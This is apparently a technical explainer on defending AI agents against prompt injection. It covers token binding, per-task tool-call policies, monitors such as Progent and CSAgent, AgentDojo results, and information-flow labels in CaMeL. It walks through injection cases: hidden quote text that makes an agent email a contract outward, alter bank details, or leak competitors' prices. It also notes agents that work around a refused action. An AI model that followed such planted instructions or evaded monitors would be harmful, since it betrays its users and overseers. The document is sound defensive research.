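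Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) makes a stolen token harder to use. The agent's software creates a pair of keys and keeps the private one. The identity service puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. With each request, the software signs a short statement that includes the address it is calling, and the receiving system checks that the signature matches the fingerprint. A thief who finds only the token in a log file cannot produce the signature. DPoP doesn't stop someone who has also copied the private key, or someone who has hijacked the agent, because the agent still signs its requests as usual. DPoP would have protected Drift's tokens only if the thieves could not also reach the private keys.

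Transaction Tokens protect a request after it has entered an organisation's systems. When the agent submits a draft order, the ordering system may call a budget service, a catalogue and a notification service. If it passed them the agent's access token, each would hold a copy that someone could steal. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026) propose in *Transaction Tokens* that the first system exchange the access token for a signed internal token that lasts minutes at most. This token carries the user's identity, the purpose of the request and details such as the amount. A compromised catalogue service could not raise a signed amount of €18,400 without invalidating the signature. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an individual proposal by Raut, would add separate fields for the agent and for the person or system that started it.

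### Connecting to another organisation's service

When one application connects to another through OAuth, the company's identity provider (the service where employees sign in) generally cannot see the connection. An employee can therefore link an agent to an outside service without the security team knowing. Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell (2026), in *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant*, describe a way to route such connections through the identity provider. It would work as follows if the procurement agent needed files from an outside contract-storage service:

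1. The officer signs in to the agent's application through the agency's identity provider, which gives the application a signed statement of who she is.
2. The application returns this statement to the identity provider and asks for access to the storage service.
3. The identity provider applies the agency's policy. If it agrees, it issues a signed grant that only the storage service's token issuer may accept.
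4. That issuer applies its own rules, exchanges the grant for an access token and decides what the token permits.

The officer sees no separate approval screen at the storage service, and the agency can permit or refuse such connections centrally. The draft also lets an application send a token identifying the agent, but Parecki and colleagues do not yet define how to check it. They warn that an application could pair a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's token and so overstate that agent's authority. The grant identifies the application, but they note that this is no substitute for identifying the agent.

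Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). It requires the agent's application to name the intended server when requesting a token, and requires the server to check that the token was meant for it (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This check protects fully only if the identity service can restrict a token to one server. An extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, described by the Agentic AI Foundation, gives the organisation's identity provider authority over which MCP servers a user may reach. This authority matters because one deployment may involve several systems and organisations (Tabata, 2026, *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*). However, the November 2025 version of MCP makes authorisation optional.

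The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, has finished some of these documents and is still working on others. IETF's *OAuth Chaining/TxnTok Impl Status* (2026) reported in June that the broader method that the Identity Assertion grant builds on had been approved and was awaiting publication.

| Standard | Main use for an agent | Status |
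|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | Proves which program is running | Open specification with working software |
| OAuth Token Exchange (RFC 8693) | Names the user and the agent in one token | Proposed Standard since January 2020 |
| Rich Authorization Requests (RFC 9396) | Describes permitted actions in detail | Proposed Standard since 2023 |
| DPoP (RFC 9449) | Ties a token to a private key | Proposed Standard since 2023 |
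| Transaction Tokens | Protects a request inside an organisation | Working-group draft, revised July 2026; next review stage planned for December |
| Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant | Lets the identity provider control connections between applications | Working-group draft, revised May 2026 |
| MCP authorisation rules | Restrict a token to one tool server | Part of the July 2026 release |

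"Proposed Standard" is a formal IETF level, and software can rely on a document that has reached it. Support for agents still lags behind the documents. Arcjet notes that Keycloak, an open-source identity server, offers the delegation part of Token Exchange only as a preview. The OpenID Foundation's *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* (March 2026) says most deployments rely on makeshift methods such as manually maintained access lists and unsigned credentials.

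### Keeping secrets away from the model

A language model can repeat anything in its context, including a token, so a credential broker, sometimes called a token vault, holds the tokens outside the model. The procurement agent's model would write only a request such as "read supplier 5207". The broker would check which agent and user the request belongs to, get the right token, attach it and send the request to the register. The model would receive only the supplier's record.

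An instruction in a quote to print the agent's credentials would then reveal nothing. The broker also lets the organisation replace a leaked key in one place instead of in many configuration files. But a broker for hundreds of agents is an attractive target, because whoever controls it can use all their connections. It also has to filter replies, because some systems include secrets in their error messages or records. Keys easily end up in ordinary business data, as the Salesforce support cases in the Drift theft showed.

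A broker cannot pass the agent's identity on to some outside services. Arcjet warns that an outside provider's access token may represent only the user and the application. In that case, the broker's log is the only record of which agent made the call.

### Systems that know only users

Many older systems don't support agent identities and accept only an employee's account. Arcjet acknowledges that an agent may need to impersonate the employee on these systems, and recommends limiting the scope and duration of the impersonation and having the token service record it.

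An organization can put a gateway in front of the old system. The agent presents its delegated token to the gateway, which checks the agent's name, the officer's name and the requested action. The gateway then signs in to the old system as the officer. It can block changes to bank details even though the officer's account allows them. The old system's log still shows only her name, so an investigator has to match its entries with the gateway's by time and record number. The gateway doesn't protect the old system if the agent can also reach it directly, for instance because the officer's password is still in a file the agent can read.

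### Agents on the user's own computer

An agent that runs on the officer's laptop under her account is harder to separate from her. Even if it has a delegated token with a narrow scope, it can instead open her browser and use the sessions where she is already signed in. Attestation does not prevent this, because the operating system reports correctly that an approved program is running under her account.

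NIST adds that local agents are hard to list in a central register and make people more likely to keep permanent credentials in files. MCP contributes to this problem because its authorisation rules are for connections over the web. Under those rules, servers that communicate with the application locally should take credentials from their environment, which usually means settings on the same machine. Other programs under the same account can often read those settings.

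The remedy is to separate the agent within the computer as well. NIST suggests running it in a sandbox, such as a tightly controlled container, where it can execute code without reaching the rest of the machine. A separate operating-system account also isolates the agent, but less strongly. Both make the agent less convenient, because the user has to choose which folders to share with it, and many people install a local agent so that it can work with all their files. A container that shares the officer's home folder and browser profile adds little protection.

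### Agents shared by many users

If the procurement agent serves a dozen officers, each request needs the right officer's name in the token. CrowdStrike argues that the agent's name isn't enough either, because the same software may do very different jobs for different people, and suggests identifying each task or session separately. The `act` field in Token Exchange has room for such an identifier, but no standard specifies how to write it or how to describe the relationship between the agent and the user. For example, a programmer who gives an agent a job delegates her own rights to it, but an employee whose HR case an agent takes from a queue does not. Without a standard, two systems may interpret the same token differently.

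Correct tokens also cannot keep officers' data separate inside the agent. Suppose the agent reads a confidential contract for one officer and saves a summary in memory shared by all its sessions. When another officer asks about the same supplier, the model may answer from the summary. The archive never receives a request, so it cannot deny access. The organisation has to separate the memory by user or check the second officer's rights before the model retrieves anything from the shared memory.

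### Misuse within the token's scope

If the agency has done all this for the procurement officer, its agent runs on a server with a verified identity and holds three tokens, each valid for one system and tied to a private key. These limits stop the original attack.

The attacker could instead write a passage that tells the agent to search the officer's mailbox for the prices that rival suppliers offered in other tenders, copy them into the notes field of the draft order, and recommend the attacker's laptops. The agent is allowed to read mail and draft orders, so every request succeeds. If the officer approves the order without reading the notes, the ordering system sends the prices to the attacker.

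Narrower rights would reduce this further. If the mail server supports it, a token limited to the three relevant emails would protect the rest of the mailbox. The agent could still copy the two competing quotes into the order, because its job is to compare them. As Arcjet explains, a valid delegation shows whose authority the agent is using, but not that the user intended a particular action. The tokens would look the same if the officer herself had asked for those notes, so to stop the leak, a system has to examine where the text came from and where it is going.

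## How does a monitor judge an action by its context?

On Monday, the procurement officer asks her agent to email the contract with supplier 4417 to the agency's lawyers, who are preparing its renewal. On Tuesday, she asks the agent to compare three laptop quotes, one of which contains hidden instructions to email the same contract to an outside address. Both times, the agent calls the mail server with a valid token and attaches a file the officer is allowed to read. The server accepts both messages if the token's scope includes `mail.send`. If the agency removes that permission, the server rejects both, and the officer has to email the lawyers herself.

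A fixed rule about recipients would help a little. If the agency limited the agent to internal addresses, the agent could not ask a supplier about a delivery date, and hidden text could still make it send the contract to a colleague with no right to see it. The agency needs a rule that the agent may send this contract to the lawyers while it works on the renewal. An administrator cannot set that up as a permanent permission, because it applies only during a task that lasts a few minutes.

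### What a monitor can check

A context-aware monitor compares each tool call with other information about the job. For Tuesday's email, it could use:

- the officer's request, which mentions quotes and an order but no contract and no outgoing mail
- the identities in the delegated token, which show that `procurement-agent` is acting for officer 2071
- the arguments of the call, here the attached file and the text of the message
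- the recipient, whose address appears nowhere in the supplier register
- the earlier steps, since the agent opened a stranger's document shortly before it tried to send the file

Provenance labels, where a system has them, add a record of where each argument came from.

Some of this information appears only as the agent works. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The agent has to read the email to learn that it must summarise recent messages and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. Once the agent has looked up the account name, a monitor can apply a stricter rule that allows the agent to post only to that account.

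The monitor's inputs are not equally trustworthy, because the officer wrote the request but a stranger wrote the quote. If the monitor were a language model that read everything, the text that misled the agent could mislead the monitor too.

### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 law review article, *Privacy as Contextual Integrity*, sets out a theory of when it is appropriate to pass on information. The theory describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it passes. Each social setting has norms about these, and a flow that breaks them violates privacy even if the information was never secret. For example, a doctor who learns of a patient's illness in confidence may tell a specialist under the norms of medicine, but not the patient's employer.

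In the procurement case, the sender, the file and the company it concerns are the same on both days, but the recipient and the terms of sharing differ. The lawyers receive the contract so they can renew it, while the outside address receives it for no reason connected with the officer's work.

*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) applies the same thinking to actions as well as to flows of data. Deleting an email may be right when the user wants to clear out junk and wrong when she is looking for evidence of a payment. A designer can use the theory to decide which questions to ask, but somebody still has to supply the norms. An experienced procurement clerk knows without a written rule that one bidder must not learn another's price, but a monitor needs that rule in a form it can check.

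### The enforcement point

An enforcement point is the component that every tool call must pass through before taking effect. It can allow the call, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. For tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a small program between the agent and the tool server can do this, because every request to run a tool uses the same `tools/call` method.

An agent can keep working after a monitor refuses one of its actions. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, can stop the agent, ask the user, or return an error message. By default, it returns a message that gives the reason, repeats the user's original task and tells the agent to try another way, so on Tuesday the officer would still get her comparison of the quotes.

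Designers must also decide what happens when no rule covers a call. Progent checks its prohibitions first, then its permissions, and refuses any call that neither covers. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that checks in the same order but sends uncovered calls to a person. This blocks less of the agent's useful work but creates more prompts for people to answer.

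In both designs, ordinary software applies the rules. The same call under the same rules always gets the same result, and no wording in a document can change that result. This only works if the agent cannot reach its tools any other way. Progent can run as a separate proxy, which requires no change to the agent's code, but the proxy cannot check calls to tools built into the agent. To cover those, a developer has to add Progent to the agent's program.

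### A policy for the laptop order

A policy for Tuesday's task might look like this in simplified form:

```
TASK    compare three laptop quotes and draft an order
FOR     officer-2071, through procurement-agent

ALLOW   read_mail      if the message is one of the three quotes
ALLOW   read_supplier  if the supplier is 5102, 5207 or 5311
ALLOW   draft_order    if the supplier is 5102, 5207 or 5311
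                       and the total is at most 25,000 euros
ASK     send_mail      if the recipient is a bidder's registered address
                       and there is no attachment
REFUSE  everything else
```

The officer selected the three emails herself, and ordinary software looked up the senders in the supplier register, so the system could write the whole policy before anyone opened a quote. The policy specifies what the task needs, which is the part of the intersection rule that directories cannot supply.

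The agent now makes four tool calls:

| Tool call | What the policy says about it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read the record of supplier 5207 | The supplier is a bidder | Allow |
| Email contract 4417 to an outside address | No rule covers it | Refuse |
| Email supplier 5102: "Does the price include delivery?" | Bidder's address, no attachment | Ask |
| Draft an order for €18,400 from supplier 5311, with the rivals' prices in the notes | The supplier is a bidder and the total is under the limit | Allow |

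The policy would also block the change to a supplier's bank details because no rule permits it. The question about delivery goes to the officer because a message to one bidder during a tender could give that bidder an advantage, and she can quickly tell from the text whether it would.

The last result is a mistake, because supplier 5311 will receive its competitors' prices if the officer approves this draft. Requiring the notes field to be empty would prevent the leak, but it would also block a note about the delivery entrance. The policy cannot separate the two notes by supplier or amount.

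For Monday's task, the system would write a different policy, with a rule that allows `send_mail` if the recipient is the legal department and the only attachment is contract 4417.

### Generating a policy for each task

An employee may give an agent dozens of different jobs in a week, and no security team can write a policy for each of them. Tsai and Bagdasarian, who work at Google, built a prototype called Conseca that has a language model write them:

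1. The developer decides in advance which information to trust. In the prototype this includes usernames, email addresses and the names of files and folders.
2. When the user makes a request, the model receives the request, the trusted information, the documentation of the tools and some sample policies. It does not receive the contents of emails or files.
3. For each tool, the model writes whether the agent may use it, any conditions on the arguments, and a reason in plain English. The developer can have the user approve this policy.
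4. Ordinary software checks each call against the policy and gives the agent the reason for any refusal.

A malicious quote therefore cannot influence the rules, but the policy writer has to guess which actions the job will need.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested the prototype with 20 file and email tasks on a simulated office computer with ten users. The agent ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Across five runs, it completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no policy, 12.0 with Conseca, and 12.2 with a fixed policy that forbade only deletion. It completed none with a fixed policy that forbade every change to files or mail, because every task required some change.

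Tsai and Bagdasarian also planted an email from an employee asking for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities. Without a policy, the agent forwarded the messages even when the user had only asked it to sort her mail. Conseca blocked the forwarding in every task except "perform the tasks in urgent emails". The test used only one planted email, so it doesn't measure an attack rate, and they describe the results as preliminary.

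### Updating the policy during the task

Conseca fixes its policy at the start, which makes the to-do list example difficult because nothing yet shows that the list will require access to Slack. Progent also begins with a policy that a language model derives from the request alone, but it lets the model propose changes after a tool call. Those proposals are risky because they depend partly on what the tool returned, which may contain an attacker's text.

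Progent therefore compares the old and new policies before it applies a change. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ is a narrowing if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

and an expansion if it allows even one call that *P* did not. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, makes the comparison. Progent applies narrowings automatically and requires approval for expansions.

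In the to-do list example, the first policy allows only a search for the email. After the agent reads it, the model proposes access to recent mail and to Slack, which is an expansion and needs approval. Once the agent looks up the account name, the model limits Slack messages to that account, and Progent applies this narrower policy immediately. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. If the model follows the instruction and proposes permission to send mail, the solver classifies the proposal as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

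The set of permitted calls can only shrink between approvals, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An organisation can also add permanent rules that no task policy can override, such as a ban on changing bank details.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that malicious text in a tool's result could lead Progent to loosen its own rules. The objection seems to concern an earlier version, since the solver's check in the revised version prevents this from happening unnoticed. But it still applies if the approver agrees to everything.

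### Preparing policies in advance

Gong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Secure and Efficient Access Control Framework for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space*, argue against writing policies while the user waits, because it takes time and the results vary. When they had a model write policies for the same functions several times, with its randomness setting at zero, the average similarity between versions was only about 0.76. Similarity in meaning, as opposed to structure, was 0.60. Two officers who made the same request could therefore get different protection.

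Their system, CSAgent, has a model write the policies while developers are preparing an application, so developers can review one set and correct it for everyone. The difficulty is that nobody yet knows what users will ask for. For each function, the model predicts the purposes a user might have and writes separate conditions for each one:

- To clean up temporary files, the agent may delete a file only if it is in a temporary folder and old enough.
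- To delete a particular file, the user must have named it, and the system must not depend on it.
- To tidy a large collection, the agent must confirm that the files are duplicates or out of date, and a recent backup must exist.

Harmless functions, such as reading the clock, always run. Dangerous ones, such as resetting the computer, always require the user's confirmation.

When a request arrives, a language model matches it to the prepared purposes while the agent starts its own planning, so the matching adds less delay. Ordinary software then checks each action. CSAgent also covers agents that click through Android apps. Since a click has no descriptive name, the developers' tool analyses the app's source code to find out what each button does.

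### How well the policies work on AgentDojo

Most studies in this field use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduced in a paper of the same name. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. The first version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Debenedetti and colleagues combined every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment:

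| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The tester places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have put it, such as in the body of an email. After the run, fixed code checks the simulated accounts to see whether the money moved or the message went out. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the judge too. A later version has more than 900 combinations, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

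AgentDojo uses three measures. Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. All three matter, because an agent that refuses to do anything has an attack success rate of zero but completes no user tasks.

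| System | Test | Attack success | Task completion | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conseca | 20 office tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro | No rate; one planted email | 14.0 tasks without it, 12.0 with it | A few seconds per policy, by estimate |
| Progent | AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% without it, 1.0% with it | About the same with and without it | No figure for delay |
| CSAgent | AgentDojo, DeepSeek-V3 | 47.18% without it, 1.97% with it | Under attack, 53.75% without it, 35.48% with it | 48.46% more time, 33.57% more tokens |

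Tokens here are the units of text that language model providers charge for. Gong and colleagues cite a slowdown of 1.94 times for Progent.

Progent's main result assumes a careless user who approves every expansion of the policy. When Shi and colleagues allowed no updates to the first policy, the attack success rate was 2.5%, so most of the protection came from the rules the model wrote before the agent read anything. They also tried three attacks designed against Progent, including text meant to make the policy model permit the attacker's tools, and these raised the success rate only slightly. That is encouraging, but they tried only three, and someone may still find a better attack, as the testers in the US government's experiment did.

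The figures for Progent and CSAgent aren't directly comparable, because the tests used different models and Shi and colleagues left out two attacker goals in the travel environment. In those attacks, planted text persuades the agent to choose a different but genuine hotel, which they consider outside Progent's purpose. CSAgent's only failures on AgentDojo were also in the travel environment, where 7.86% of attacks succeeded, and Gong and colleagues also consider them out of scope. So neither group claims that its system would stop a quote that persuades the agent to recommend the wrong laptops.

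CSAgent greatly reduces how many tasks the agent completes, most of all in the Slack tests, where completion under attack fell from 64.76% to 18.10%. Many Slack tasks depend on web pages, which Gong and colleagues had marked as untrusted. They also ended each task at the first refusal, whereas Progent lets the agent try again. In normal use, a person could step in and more tasks would succeed.

Gong and colleagues report that CSAgent defends against more than 99.36% of attacks. This figure is an average across AgentDojo and two other tests, which used mismatched pairs of requests and actions instead of a hijacked agent. It also counts attacks that would have failed without CSAgent. On AgentDojo, CSAgent stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which is still a strong result.

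### Results from 2026

Attack success on AgentDojo is near 1%, which leaves little room to show further improvement, so researchers have begun to use harder tests. *StepGuard* (2026) describes one called AgentDyn, which has longer tasks and includes documents with instructions that the agent should follow. A monitor that blocked every action prompted by a document would make the agent fail many of these tasks.

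*ActGov* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with three kinds of rules. Some limit the agent to the tools the task needs, some forbid certain actions in every task, and some impose a condition, such as approval when it is unclear where an argument came from. While the agent works, a language model only fills in a fixed form about each tool call, recording, for example, whether an argument came from an untrusted source. Ordinary software then decides whether to allow the call. The paper reports fewer successful attacks on the AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks than with earlier defences, with little loss of useful work.

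Before deployment, a solver searches for any combination of entries on this form that would satisfy the policy but break a stated safety requirement. If it finds one, a language model revises the rules and the solver checks again, until it finds no more. Administrators then review the result. The solver can catch gaps and contradictions that a human reviewer might miss in a long list of rules. *NOMOS* (2026) similarly converts an organisation's written policies into checks on tool calls, which software verifies in advance.

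Shang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPolicyForge*, made their test harder by including only violations in which the agent uses a tool it has permission to use, so the monitor has to judge the arguments and the circumstances. They compared an agent that had the policy in its instructions with one whose calls passed through a separate model trained to spot violations. The separate model reduced attack success by 40 to 44% and rejected fewer legitimate calls.

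This is a relative reduction, so more than half of the attacks that succeeded against the instructions alone still succeeded against the trained model. If 20% of attacks succeeded against the instructions alone, 11 or 12% would succeed against the trained model. The difference from the 1% on AgentDojo may be partly due to the kind of attack. If an agent is summarising mail, an attacker who wants it to send money needs a tool the task doesn't require, so a short list of permitted tools stops him. Such a list wouldn't stop the attack that puts rival prices in the notes field, because that attack needs only `draft_order`, which the task already requires.

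### When the policy is wrong

A sample policy in Tsai and Bagdasarian's paper shows how easily a model can make mistakes. The user, Alice, asks the agent to answer any urgent emails about work. The policy lets the agent send mail from Alice to addresses that contain `@work.com`, if the subject contains "urgent". The pattern as printed doesn't require the address to end there, so it would apparently accept `eve@work.com.example.net`, which belongs to someone else. The policy would also block a reply with the subject "Re: server down", however urgent the problem. According to the explanation beside the rule, the recipient must be a colleague, so a reviewer who read only that would miss the first error.

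A solver can prove that a policy meets the written requirements, but it cannot add a requirement that someone left out. If nobody at the agency states that bidders must not see each other's prices, a policy that lets them do so can still pass every check. Gong and colleagues prove that CSAgent runs no unsafe action if its policies include every necessary condition, but they acknowledge that this assumption is unrealistic.

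Errors also occur when an attacker's tool resembles a legitimate one. On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description similar to a legitimate tool's, and Shi and colleagues doubt that a person could have told the two apart without knowing which tools to trust. When they wrote the rules by hand with that information, no attack succeeded.

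A vague request makes it hard for the policy writer to set narrow limits. "Compare these three quotes" rules out most of what an attacker would want, but "deal with my inbox" could justify reading, forwarding or deleting almost anything. Conseca permitted the planted request in the one task where the user had told the agent to follow any instructions in urgent emails, so the policy correctly reflected what she had said. A system could ask her to be more specific, but people often use an agent because they don't want to spell everything out.

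Strict rules interrupt legitimate work, as the completion figures show. In the Conseca tests, the policies sometimes refused steps that the task didn't strictly need, such as creating an empty file before writing a summary, and the simple agent failed to find another way. A more capable agent usually finds one, but it may be just as unacceptable as the refused action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that a person who refuses an action may object to its purpose as well as its method. For example, if the monitor stops the agent from emailing a contract, the agent may put the file in a shared folder that outsiders can open. A policy that refuses actions by default prevents such workarounds better than a list of forbidden actions.

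Checking calls one at a time also misses harm that builds up, such as when an agent sends a thousand emails that may each be harmless alone. Tsai and Bagdasarian suggest rules about sequences of calls, such as allowing a reply only if the sender asked for one, but warn that these are hard to write because a task can unfold in many ways.

### Asking a person

When the rules don't settle a case, the enforcement point can hold the call for the user to decide. With a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate against Progent on AgentDojo fell to zero, and only 6% of policy updates needed a decision. But Shi and colleagues assumed a highly security-aware reviewer who would never allow payments to unrestricted recipients and would notice a malicious address.

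*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how 113 people without a professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The study divided them into three groups. The first group approved or refused each action. In the second, a model reviewed the actions automatically. The third set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

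The group that set its own rules had the weakest protection. The share of overreaching actions it blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points lower than with the automatic reviewer. Most participants had put off the decision by choosing "ask", which made up 114 of the group's 140 rules, and they tended to approve actions when prompted. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133, and the other 15 ran under "allow" rules.

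These numbers imply that the group had 35 members, who faced a total of 245 overreaching actions and let through about 60%. They approved at least 58% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Even the people who reviewed every action let through roughly 40%. Some of these approvals may have been sincere, since a user can be happy with an action she didn't request. The agent also overreached on its own, and an attacker who deliberately made the actions look normal could get more approvals.

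Frequent prompts make the problem worse because users begin to approve them reflexively, which NIST warned about and security researchers call approval fatigue. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle files, and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the system approved actions automatically, often because the user had turned off prompts that could number in the hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt lacked information the user needed. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. People chose to submit these reports, so the counts don't show how often approval fails overall.

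Prompts like this are common. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most products show the raw command on a single line, and that some ask "Allow this action?" with no details. According to the survey, only prompts that depend on an action's risk could combine few interruptions with high security, but as of May 2026 it had found none in a commercial product.

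The number of prompts can fall substantially. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested designs that tie each approval to the exact effects of an action. With simulated approvers, the designs needed an average of 0.75 prompts per task on AgentDojo's 97 harmless tasks, and every task succeeded. At that rate, an officer who gave her agent 20 jobs a day would see about 15 prompts. According to the study, fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones concern the actions that matter. Limits on repeated requests give an attacker fewer chances, but the person approving each request can still make a mistake.

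Tying approval to effects also prevents the agent from changing an action after the officer approves it. If she approves a question to supplier 5102 about delivery, the agent cannot then attach a contract to the message, because her approval covers only the text she saw. But she can judge only the effects that the prompt shows. If the prompt for the laptop order showed only the supplier and the total of €18,400, she would probably approve it, and two competitors' prices would go out in the notes. She would be much more likely to stop the leak if the prompt showed that supplier 5311 was about to receive them.

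## Can a monitor track where an agent's data and instructions came from?

The policy for the laptop order could not distinguish a harmless note about the delivery entrance from one that contained rival prices. The officer supplied the delivery instructions, while the prices came from two competitors' confidential quotes. Information-flow control lets the monitor track where text came from. It attaches provenance labels to each piece of data the agent reads, calculates labels for whatever the agent produces from that data, and checks them before each tool call. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976.

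### Two labels and two rules

Each piece of data carries one label for who may receive it and another for who may have written it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give a rule for combining each kind. If an agent produces *z* from *x* and *y*, then

readers(*z*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*z*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

When an agent combines two sources, the result may go only to people who may read both, and anyone who could have written either source could have influenced it. Suppose the agent compares two quotes, one that only the agency and supplier 5102 may read and another that only the agency and supplier 5207 may read. The comparison may go only to the agency, and both suppliers count as possible writers.

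A simpler version replaces the list of writers with a single mark, trusted or untrusted. A result is trusted only if all its inputs are. Because it's hard to tell which sentences in a language model's context influenced its answer, the system makes the pessimistic assumption that all of them did.

Costa and colleagues check the labels against two basic policies:

- The agent may take a consequential action, such as changing a record, only if the decision and its details depend on trusted data alone.
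- The agent may send data only to people on that data's list of readers.

A system can relax the rule about readers when the decision to send data is trusted. For example, if the officer asks the agent to send a contract to an outside auditor, and the agent has read nothing untrusted, the officer has chosen to let the auditor read it.

### From the hostile quote to the outside address

In the procurement case, the officer's request is trusted and contains nothing confidential. The quote from supplier 5311, with its hidden instructions, is untrusted, and only the agency and 5311 may read it. The contract with supplier 4417 is trusted, and only the agency and 4417 may read it. The agent's context takes on the combined labels of everything the agent has read:

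| Step | Trust label of the context | Permitted readers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the officer's request | Trusted | Anyone | No tool call |
| Open the quote from 5311 | Untrusted | Agency, 5311 | Allow |
| Change 4417's bank details | Untrusted | Agency, 5311 | Refuse: the context is untrusted |
| Open the contract with 4417 | Untrusted | Agency | Allow |
| Email the contract to an outside address | Untrusted | Agency | Refuse: the address is not a permitted reader |

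The trust label stops the change of bank details, which the list of readers would allow because that data stays inside the agency. The list of readers stops the email. The exception for trusted decisions doesn't apply, because the agent decided to send the file after reading the quote. Both actions are blocked even if nobody recognises the white text as an attack.

The labels also cover the rival prices. Supplier 5311 is not permitted to read the other two quotes, so it must not receive text copied from them. But the draft order stays inside the agency at first, so the label has to stay on the notes field until the ordering system is ready to send the order, and that system has to check the label before sending it.

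The same rules also interfere with the officer's own task. Once the agent has opened the quotes, its context is untrusted, so a strict system would stop it from drafting an order. CaMeL and FIDES, the two best-known systems of this kind, deal with this by keeping the text of the quotes away from the model that chooses the actions.

### CaMeL: a plan written before the quotes are open

Debenedetti, the first author of the AgentDojo paper, presented CaMeL with colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2025. It builds on a design by the programmer Simon Willison that uses two language models. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works:

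1. A planner model receives the user's request and writes the whole job as a short program. It never sees the untrusted text.
2. An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from untrusted text, a second model extracts it. This model has no tools, and the interpreter stores its answer as a variable.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. Before each tool call, a policy function examines the arguments and their labels, and allows or refuses the call.

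For the laptop order, the planner might write this program (the tool names are invented):

```python
quotes = {s: read_quote(s) for s in ["5102", "5207", "5311"]}
prices = {s: extract("total price in euros", quotes[s], float)
          for s in quotes}
best = min(prices, key=prices.get)
draft_order(supplier=best, total=prices[best])
```

The hidden passage cannot add a call to the supplier register or the mail server, because the program was complete before anyone opened a quote. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, call this property control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can decide which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot create a new one.

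A fixed program doesn't protect the values that pass through it. Nikolaou and colleagues give a sample plan that reads a chat channel, extracts Bob's email address and sends a message about a meeting to that address. An attacker who posts a false address for Bob in the channel receives the message, even though every line of the plan runs as written. With the labels, a policy can prevent this by refusing any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source.

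CaMeL and FIDES both assume that the user, the planner model and the tools are trustworthy. Their guarantees therefore do not cover an attacker who hides instructions in a tool's description or a planner that misunderstands the request.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

Two papers describe CaMeL's performance on AgentDojo differently. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that it stopped nearly all attacks while completing a comparable number of tasks. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports a loss of up to 30% in completed tasks for CaMeL and similar systems.

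Peters-Gill and colleagues tested newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which a coordinating agent divides work among two to four specialised agents. They ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. Using CaMeL in every agent reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%. These runs used no data policies, so the improvement came from the fixed plan alone.

The average combines very different results for different models. CaMeL reduced attack success from 36.1% to 0.5% with GPT-4.1, but GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because in a large evaluation, testers who adapted their attacks succeeded against every leading model. For the newest models, CaMeL's design is therefore a stronger reason to use it than these measurements are.

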